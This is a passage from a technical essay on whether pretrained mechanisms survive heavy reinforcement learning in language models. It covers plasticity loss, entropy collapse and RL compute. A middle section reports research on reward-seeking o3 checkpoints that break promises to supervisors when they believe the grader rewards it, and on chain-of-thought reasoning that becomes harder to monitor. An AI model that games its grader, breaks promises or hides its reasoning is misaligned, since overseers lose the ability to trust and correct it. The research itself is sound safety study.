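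If this view is right, the light-RL studies are much weaker evidence for selection than they seem, because both views predict that a model will reuse pretrained mechanisms early in training. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues ended while the model still solved far fewer problems than the base model could with repeated attempts, so it could hardly have shown what training does after that gap closes.

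The best evidence against this view comes from the direction of the weight changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models and seven algorithms. They subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it and broke the difference into simple components. The largest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew roughly linearly throughout training. They could extrapolate the final update from an early stretch of a run, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the performance. If training switched from reusing old computation to building new computation, this line should turn, and they did not see it do so. This is evidence against an early switch, but it can't rule out one in runs longer than those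 they studied.

The Beam report also finds that a model's behaviour before RL and the advantage each behaviour has under the reward together predict its behaviour afterwards. Predictable behaviour can still change, however, and the report says that the prevalence of a behaviour "can change dramatically through RL".

A third possibility is that the gains from reuse run out and nothing replaces them. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese news account of a podcast with three AI researchers, reports that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said the gains from training one base model indefinitely eventually level off, which is why developers return to pretraining. Millidge also said that mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that uses large amounts of synthetic reasoning data, takes a model 80% of the way to its final RL checkpoint. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill,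 described a model's pass rate on a single task jumping from 0.5% to 90%, and said that averaging over dozens of tasks hides such jumps. These are practitioners' impressions, but O'Neill's is a reason for caution about smooth curves, because a model could acquire many small new computations abruptly while its average score rose steadily.

### When written reasoning costs something

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from there on the next pass. But every token takes time and money, and a developer may cap the length of an answer or penalize it.

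Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per token. A model that writes 200 tokens of working and is right 95% of the time earns 0.75 on average. If it answers directly in 5 tokens and is right 70% of the time, it earns 0.695, so RL still favours writing out the working. Once direct answers are right 80% of the time, they earn 0.795, and RL starts to favour them. The network then has to do internally the steps it used to write out. Pretraining may not have built mechanisms for that, because the worked solutions in its data include the written steps.

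Some evidence for this view is that written reasoning drifts away from ordinary language when training rewards only the outcome. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. An outcome reward doesn't depend on readability, so only habits from pretraining keep the text readable, and reinforcement learning can weaken those habits.

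But drift in the text is weak evidence about the network's internal computation. R1-Zero's base model had learned both English and Chinese in pretraining, and switching between them may require no new computation. Shorter or stranger text would support the argument only if the network were also doing more of its reasoning internally, between tokens.

Ordinary RL doesn't obviously push models towards silent computation. According to *Steepest Paths First*, standard gradients favour longer reasoning, and changing the prompts and token budgets reverses the trend. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor, meaning that an observer who reads it can better predict or detect what the model does. The pressure towards silent computation therefore depends heavily on how much a developer penalises length, and more RL without such a penalty could even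 push models to do more of their reasoning in writing.

Some evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry further scaling could make this reasoning harder to monitor, and OpenAI later found that its Astra model's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. This decline is consistent with the argument, but it isn't evidence that RL was the cause.

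Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This is the best reply to the argument from brevity, because if RL were the main cause of unwritten reasoning, that ability should depend mostly on how much RL a model had received. An earlier OpenAI result also fits poorly with the idea that RL gives models more control over their written reasoning. In two families of open-weight models, the ability to control that reasoning on request rose somewhat with model size and fell quickly with more post-training. This is a weaker reply, because controlling written reasoning on request is a different skill from reasoning silently.

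The finding by Wang and colleagues changes what the argument can show more than it removes the practical concern. A better base model can do more without writing out its reasoning. If a developer penalises length, RL may just select the unwritten computation that the model already learned in pretraining. The written reasoning would then disappear even though the pretrained mechanisms persisted.

### Strategies that work everywhere

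Frontier developers train on many kinds of task in one run. This variety should favour general strategies, because a strategy that works in every environment is rewarded more often than a trick that works in only one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns arguments of this kind into a formal model called Trait Selection Decomposition. The decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test claims that have mostly been qualitative. The team tested it across RL pipelines.

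A simple calculation shows why the variety of environments could matter. Suppose a local trick starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy, training lasts 10,000 updates, and each update adds 0.001 to the log-weight of whatever earned reward in it. With a single environment, both gain 10, and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With 100 environments, each local trick gains only 0.1 while the general strategy still gains 10. The general strategy ends up about 20 times as common as any one trick, although the total compute hasn't changed.

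The calculation leaves out that training reinforces a strategy only when the model uses it, so rare strategies grow slowly. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can still win when it starts out rare, as long as its initial probability isn't zero. The lower that probability, the more diverse training has to be, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

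The weak point in this argument against mechanism persistence is the assumption that general mechanisms would be new. Arithmetic, checking one's work and reading instructions carefully also help in many environments, and base models have at least the beginnings of all three. Varied training could therefore strengthen the most general inherited mechanisms and keep them from being replaced by ones that work only in particular environments. It is also not settled that reward-seeking would be the general strategy that training favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motives that would do well under selection, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

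### Later checkpoints of o3 and their grader

The most striking evidence that a long RL run can change how a model decides comes from OpenAI's o3. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied checkpoints from a run that trained only for capabilities, without safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. The two usually coincide, so the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

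They separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic articles and textbooks in which, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention either preference. As Højmark and colleagues define it,

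grader gap = rate(comprehensions when the grader wants them) − rate(comprehensions when the grader doesn't)

with the other authority wanting the opposite each time. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Two copies are necessary because a single one might use comprehensions merely because it had just read so much about them.

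The gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer, so RL had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

A test of honesty gave larger differences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

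| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of the grader's preferences. This makes the absolute rates harder to interpret, but the difference between the two copies still grew almost fivefold.

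They also checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew, and it seems to measure what it is meant to. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and each copy favoured its own target on short Python tasks. The average gap was 86 points in another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, and 33 points in the unmodified model.

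It's less clear how general the trend is. Meinke (2026), a co-author of the study, writes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that models are now "pretty convergently reward-seeking". But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause, but the result does show that RLVR doesn't always produce the trend.

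### A changed motive on old machinery

The o3 result is about behaviour, so it does not prove that long RL rebuilds a model's internal computation. A small change in mechanism may be enough to change a model's motives greatly.

Meinke gives the example of a model that could cheat by writing the expected test results directly into its code, but refrains because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. Another model might refrain because the user wants working software. Both models behave the same way and earn the same reward, and they may use the same mechanisms to read the task, write the program and anticipate the tests, but a different consideration determines each model's action.

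RL can change that without building either consideration. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) adapts a framework from *Physics of RL* in which a model begins with several motives it might act on, and a highly rewarded action strengthens whichever motive produced it. Pretraining text contains plenty about examiners, marking schemes and pupils who write what the examiner wants, so a base model may already represent what a grader is looking for. RL may only have to connect this representation more strongly to the choice of action. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found also existed in the base model but caused backtracking only after further training. If o3 changed in the same way, only the weak version of persistence would hold, not the causal version.

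RL may also have built a detailed model of graders that the base model lacked. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, and their experiment doesn't show where those beliefs are represented or when that representation formed. Their closest evidence about internals comes from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. By their account of the card, Fable 5 keeps track more and more of whether it could gain reward by exploiting flaws in its environment, and this tracking can influence what it does. That suggests a change in the model's internal processing, though RL could have produced it by either strengthening an old feature or making a new one.

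Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) can reconcile the selection view with large changes in motive. In this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* places motives among the features that simulate such characters, between the model's input and the lower-level features that determine the output tokens. A late o3 checkpoint might then be a different character, closer to an ambitious exam candidate than to a helpful colleague, simulated by the same underlying mechanisms.

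"The Persona Selection Model" leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains, and how this might change in future. Critics think selection among characters may describe light RL well but will fail as an account of heavy RL, because RL strengthens whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would adopt it. They point to written reasoning that becomes harder for people to read, since a character drawn from human text should keep reasoning in something like human language. This objection is stronger against the idea that the assistant stays human-like than against mechanism persistence, because a model could stop resembling any human character and still compute its answers with parts that pretraining built.

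## The view that pretrained structure is hard to change later

The resistance view holds that pretrained mechanisms survive heavy reinforcement learning (RL), even where a different computation would earn more reward, because the network has become hard to change. The evidence comes mostly from research on plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. Networks do lose plasticity, including language models. But a network that learns badly may still lose what it learned before, so plasticity loss is weak evidence that pretrained mechanisms will persist.

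### How a network becomes harder to train

To measure plasticity, researchers pause training, copy the network, train the copy on a new task for a fixed number of steps, and then discard it. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define the plasticity of a network with weights θ as

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

Here θ* is the weights after that short training, ℓ is the loss on a randomly chosen new task, and b is a fixed baseline. If a fresh network reaches a loss of 0.2, but the same network reaches only 0.5 after a million steps of other training, its plasticity has fallen by 0.3.

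One of several things that can go wrong inside a network is that units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the input below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient that would adjust its incoming weights is also zero. The unit then stays off unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive again. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that many units stop responding just after an abrupt change of task. The network's predictions are confident but wrong at that moment, so the gradients are large, and the first updates tend to shift a unit's input in the same direction for all examples.

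Weights also tend to grow during training, and a step of fixed size turns a longer weight vector less. When a normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size, only the direction of the weights just before that layer affects its output. A perpendicular step of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees.

Units can also become redundant. The rank of a layer's representation is roughly the number of independent quantities it carries. If 512 units fall into 40 groups whose members always rise and fall together, the layer passes on only about 40 independent quantities, so later layers have less information from which to compute anything new.

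Finally, the loss surface can become sharper, meaning more curved. Along a single direction w with loss λw²/2, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so training converges only if η is below 2/λ. If the curvature λ rises from 10 to 100, the limit on the learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Progress along every less curved direction becomes ten times slower, regardless of the size of the gradients.

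None of these changes alone accounts for every case. Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained 128 small RL agents and found that the correlations with plasticity loss changed sign between settings. Larger weights went with more plasticity loss on one set of images and slightly less on another. They thought the shape of the loss surface was the best explanation, because later checkpoints learned new tasks more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) argues instead that networks lose plasticity because the loss surface becomes flat in more directions. Lyle and colleagues (2024) conclude that several independent causes produce similar symptoms, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

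### Small networks, 2022 to 2024

The best-known demonstrations are now dated, and none involved a language model. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained an image network on thousands of two-way classification tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

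In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, the RL algorithm that GRPO is based on. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task never changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode and most of the network's units had gone dormant. This is a poor example of persistence, since the network lost the way of walking it had learned.

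A second line of work concerns the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new data points. In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh network learned quickly from the same agent's stored data, so the problem was in the first agent's network and not its data.

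The remedy was to periodically reinitialise the last layers, or sometimes the whole network, while keeping the stored data. This raised the average of the middle half of scores from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games, and from 501 to 656 for one algorithm on simulated robots.

These results only partly apply to language models. RL for language models usually makes at most a few updates on each batch of rollouts before sampling new ones, which is far from 100,000 updates on 100 data points. The data also changes more gradually. When Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels and then changed 1% of the labels at a time, the networks learned almost as well as before, but changing 10% at a time did much more harm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds that the problem is less serious when change is gradual. The switch from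 predicting text to earning reward is abrupt, but it happens only once or a few times in a model's training.

In the same 2024 paper, combining layer normalisation with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept networks learning through 20 successive tasks. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made networks less able to keep learning in their tests, though they agree that keeping weights small helps.

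### Plasticity loss in language models

Most language models use both normalisation and weight decay, but they can still lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how fast the copy's loss fell. At first, more training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made Vietnamese harder to learn, from the second cycle on in the smallest models but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Three small models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed, so plasticity loss does not require abrupt changes of task.

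They fitted a formula to the point at which learning starts to get harder:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model with one billion parameters should reach that point after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the formula gives about 390 trillion tokens, 26 times what DeepSeek used. Counting only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token gives about 36 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the model sizes tested, but neither suggests that a large model has already lost its plasticity when RL begins.

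Passing that point may not matter much either. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter version should be well past it. Yet researchers favour that model for RL experiments because it improves readily. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and differences between languages often hid it. They also measured next-token prediction in a new language, which may be weak evidence about learning from reward.

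Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested RL itself and found a larger effect, but its source was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with GRPO. These are average scores over eight benchmarks:

| Starting point for RL | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
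|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

During RL, the model with 32 passes had larger gradients than the other model, but its weights moved less, as expected on a sharper loss surface. To repair the model, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the base model, then reset the few neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions to their base values.

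Moving the model back towards its pretrained weights restored its plasticity. Fine-tuning had made the network less adaptable than it was after pretraining, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pretrained structure were hard to change later. Thirty-two passes of fine-tuning is also deliberately extreme. On tool-use tasks, too much SFT lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score after RL only from 47.2 to 45.1.

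### Early training that later training cannot undo

Two older findings come closer to supporting the resistance view, because in both, networks did worse with earlier training than without it.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) compared transformers trained from scratch on Python code with transformers first pretrained on English text. Pretraining helped when there was little code to learn from. A pretrained 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one trained from scratch on roughly a thousand times as much. But with plenty of code, the smallest pretrained models did worse than those trained from scratch, and the gap remained even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as models of that size can make good use of. The paper calls this effect ossification.

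Ossification is the most direct evidence that pretrained structure can block a better solution. But it appeared in models of around a million parameters, with training settings chosen for learning from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues say that better tuning might prevent it in such models and that large models may well behave differently. Ossification also requires a lot of new data, and whether heavy RL supplies enough depends on how much the model learns per unit of compute.

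Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that an early period of training largely determines what a network can learn afterwards. They blurred the training images for a number of epochs, then trained the network on sharp images for another 160. When they removed the blur after about epoch 40 to 60, the final error was up to three times as high as normal, and further training did not correct it. Blur introduced later in training did little or no harm. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels during the early period had no lasting effect.

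If language models behave similarly, later training might seldom replace the features closest to the input, such as those that combine tokens into words, but could still change how the model uses them. That would support the weak version of persistence, in which feature directions survive, more than the causal version. The comparison is loose because blur hid information that the network later needed, whereas pretraining text includes worked solutions to many of the problems used in RL.

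### Entropy collapse

RL on language models often stalls for a different reason. The entropy of a policy measures how varied its choices are:

H = −Σ p log p

RL tends to lower a policy's entropy because it reinforces responses that the policy already samples. For example, a policy that gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1 at some point in a response has an entropy of 0.33 there (with natural logarithms). If training moves those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06. As the rollouts for a problem become alike, so do their rewards, and GRPO's advantages are zero more often. The network may still be able to learn, but rollouts with identical rewards give it no training signal.

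Training a network on good solutions from another source would help distinguish entropy collapse from plasticity loss. A network whose entropy has collapsed should be able to learn from these solutions, whereas the agent in the experiment by Nikishin and colleagues could not make use of data from which a fresh network learned quickly.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that benchmark score R and entropy H follow a simple curve during training:

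R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. At an entropy of 0.6, the model scores 0.34. Reducing the entropy to 0.1 raises the score by 0.14, to 0.48. Reducing it to zero, where the model always gives the same answer, adds only another 0.02. Two measurements early in the run are enough to calculate a and b, and therefore the ceiling of b − a, which further training on the same curve would not raise.

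Such a ceiling depends at least partly on the training recipe, even though it looks like a limit set by the pretrained model. The curve describes runs in which entropy falls unchecked. Cui and colleagues got better results by restraining updates on the small share of tokens that contribute most to that fall.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used a similar restart on a stalled run of a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could take up to 75 turns with its tools. When the agent's entropy collapsed and its reward levelled off, they went back to the checkpoint from step 20, added a stronger entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Reward began to rise again, and the agent did better in validation than in the original run. This was a single short run, and because it restarted from an earlier checkpoint, it doesn't show that the collapsed weights could still learn.

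A narrowing policy can also damage old abilities. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, worked out how training on a response y to one problem x changes the probability of a response y′ to another problem x′:

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η K A

η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the first response, and K is the dot product of the gradients for the two responses. If K is positive, penalising a wrong answer to the first problem also makes y′ less likely, even if y′ is correct. During RL on mathematics, they found that correct solutions written by the base model lost probability as the model trained on other problems. After about 300 steps, pass@256 had fallen below the base model's. The updates also disturbed other problems more and more as training went on, which earlier research links to plasticity loss. If pretrained abilities were rigid, updates aimed at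 other problems should have left them alone.

### Why a stalled run is weak evidence of persistence

Resistance to change is evidence for mechanism persistence only when a network reaches a high reward while unable to replace its old computations. In most of these experiments, the network fails to reach a high reward. A developer whose run stalls is unlikely to release the result as her best model, and instead changes the settings or starts again from a different base. The heavily trained models that people use come from runs that kept improving, and we can't learn from stalled runs whether the successful ones reused old mechanisms or built new ones.

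A network that can no longer learn new tasks can still forget old ones, and researchers treat these as separate problems. A unit that goes dormant no longer contributes to any computation, including the one it learned in pretraining.

Results on catastrophic overtraining suggest that longer pretraining can make models more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as plasticity loss and note that it fits their formula, which predicts that plasticity loss begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model of that size.

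But Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. This suggests the networks were not becoming rigid, since a rigid network would hardly react to a small change in its weights. If the same holds under RL, longer pretraining would make old mechanisms easier to break. The effect may not be general, because Springer and colleagues found no consistent sign of it in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion tokens. In chess experiments, models with longer pretraining learned faster under RL. Small weight changes during RL don't prove rigidity, because a task may require only a small change.

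### Remedies and what they do to old mechanisms

The view also assumes that developers won't treat the problem, but they have several ways to do so. Weight decay is already routine. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that a typical strength of 0.1 did not prevent plasticity loss, but they cite work in which stronger decay improved plasticity while making pretraining performance somewhat worse. In RL, developers can add an entropy bonus, lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint, as Tai and colleagues did. DeepSeek also regularly replaces the reference policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the model close to its starting point throughout a long run.

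Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which resets the least-used units during training. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the network's output. In one of their experiments, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. An image classifier that learned 100 classes five at a time ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation eliminated that gap. The method is still mostly a research tool for small networks, but it shows that long training doesn't inevitably cause plasticity loss. If pretrained mechanisms survived only because the network had trouble learning, a fix like this would remove the reason to expect them to survive.

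Other remedies would help to preserve pretrained mechanisms. Liu and colleagues made RL more effective by pulling the weights back towards the base model. A developer who did this before every round of RL might get a model that keeps learning and still relies on pretrained mechanisms. Those mechanisms would then persist because of this training method, and developers who train differently could not count on the same result.

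## Whether equal compute means equal change

Reported reinforcement learning (RL) compute rose from a few per cent of pretraining compute in early 2025 to more than 100% for some models in 2026. But RL that uses as much compute as pretraining doesn't necessarily change a network as much. For the same compute, a pass/fail reward gives a model tens of thousands of times less information than text does. This limits how much new knowledge RL can add, but it limits new ways of computing much less.

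### How much reinforcement learning developers use

Few developers publish both their pretraining compute and their reinforcement learning compute. DeepSeek has done so for two models, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated the ratio for three. The evidence for xAI's Grok 4 is a chart from the launch video, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Two secondary accounts, Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) and Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, report figures for Composer, a series of coding models from the software company Cursor.

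| Model | Date | Share of pretraining compute | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours of RL | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 20% | estimated operations in RL | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | under 1% | estimated operations in RL | Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | under 0.01% | estimated operations in RL | Epoch AI |
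| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | RL, as drawn on xAI's chart | Ord |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | all post-training | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | all post-training | Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | continued pretraining and RL together | calculated from Creeta |

The figures for R1-Zero and R1 differ by a factor of five, although the two models share a base. DeepSeek reported GPU-hours, about 100,000 for RL against 2.66 million for pretraining. Epoch AI instead estimated the number of operations in RL, at 6 × 10²³, before DeepSeek published its hours. That estimate looks too high, because the chips DeepSeek used can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI, and so could perform at most 3.6 × 10²³ in 100,000 hours. Epoch AI also assumes that RL runs chips at only 5 to 20% of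 their peak, because generating text uses them inefficiently. On that assumption, R1-Zero's RL took 0.6 to 2.4% as many operations as pretraining.

The low figures for Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning are also misleading, because they leave out compute spent on RL for other models. Before RL, developers fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on reasoning written by R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by o3-mini, so both benefited from the RL already done on those models.

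Cursor's compute figures include training other than RL. The company scaled up RL twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 on the same base model, and Digital Applied reports that post-training then used more compute than the base's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Creeta reports that about 85% of total compute went into Cursor's own training, leaving 15% for the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But that 85% includes further pretraining on code by next-token prediction. If this took 20 of the 85 percentage points, RL used nearly twice as much compute as the original and further pretraining combined. If it took 40, RL used less than the two combined.

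The largest laboratories disclose less. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute, but OpenAI's graph gives no absolute numbers. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between RL and pretraining compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a later clarification that this total includes RL. The total doesn't give the ratio of RL to pretraining, since a model under that limit could have received almost any mixture of the two.

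### One bit per rollout

A pass/fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the result is easy to predict. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn from pretraining and from RL. Pretraining reveals the correct next token at every position. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a trained model already predicts most of the text, so Ord estimates that the average token adds about 3 bits. A 10,000-token document therefore provides about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token rollout with a pass/fail reward provides at most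 one. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it receives a pass/fail reward, the ratio is a hundred times larger.

Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, and RL takes about two more because the model must first generate the token. The compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore be enough for RL on 11.1 trillion tokens, or 1.1 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. Those rollouts would provide at most one bit of information each, or 1.1 billion bits in total, about 40,000 times less than the roughly 44 trillion bits from pretraining.

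Ord warns that these are upper limits. A network may not absorb all the information available, and much of what it absorbs from the web is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. By contrast, whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task. A finer-grained reward could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

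The ceiling is also less restrictive than the ratio of 40,000 suggests. At 32 questions per step, R1-Zero's whole run produced 5.3 million rollouts and at most 0.67 megabytes of reward information. That is very little for storing facts, but a sorting algorithm can be written in less than a kilobyte. The run with a ratio of one could receive 139 megabytes. By this argument, RL is unlikely to replace what a model knows about history or chemistry, but it could add many new procedures.

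Ord expects the shortage of information to limit the breadth of RL's gains more than their depth, so that models become highly skilled at the tasks developers train and improve less elsewhere. If so, heavy RL should leave most mechanisms for untrained subjects unchanged. This prediction is uncertain because an update can damage an ability without teaching the model anything about it. Ord notes that training DeepMind's agents on one Atari game with RL usually made it harder for them to learn another, and Nguyen and colleagues saw language models lose correct solutions to some problems while training on others.

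### Low-rank adapters

If RL provides few bits, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to hold what it teaches. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A low-rank adapter freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the correction has only 8,192 adjustable numbers. It depends on one direction in the matrix's input and changes the output along one direction.

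"LoRA Without Regret" reports that in RL experiments on mathematics, training even a rank-one adapter worked as well as training all the weights. The paper attributes this to how little information RL provides. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer, while a rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset was too large for their capacity.

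This is good evidence that light RL needs only small additions to a pretrained network. A change that reads one existing direction and writes another could have given the backtracking direction studied by Ward and colleagues its new causal role. The result also fits Cai and colleagues' finding that one component of the weight change accounts for nearly all the improvement. But equal scores don't prove that full training finds the same solution as the adapter. Cursor updated all the weights of Composer 2, and its procedure didn't confine the changes to a few directions.

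The explanation from bits also implies that the result could fail in heavier training. If 1.1 billion rollouts each carried a full bit, they would provide about 370 bits for each parameter in that 3-million-parameter adapter, far more than it could store. Rank-one success at 320,000 bits therefore doesn't show that rank one will be enough when reinforcement learning compute equals pretraining compute.

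### How a little information can change a lot

Choosing among things a network can already do takes little information. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, RL made a model write nearly all its solutions in just one of three formats from its pretraining data. Specifying one format out of three takes 1.6 bits, yet the choice changed almost every answer. Such a choice can change a model's behavior dramatically while its pretrained mechanisms persist.

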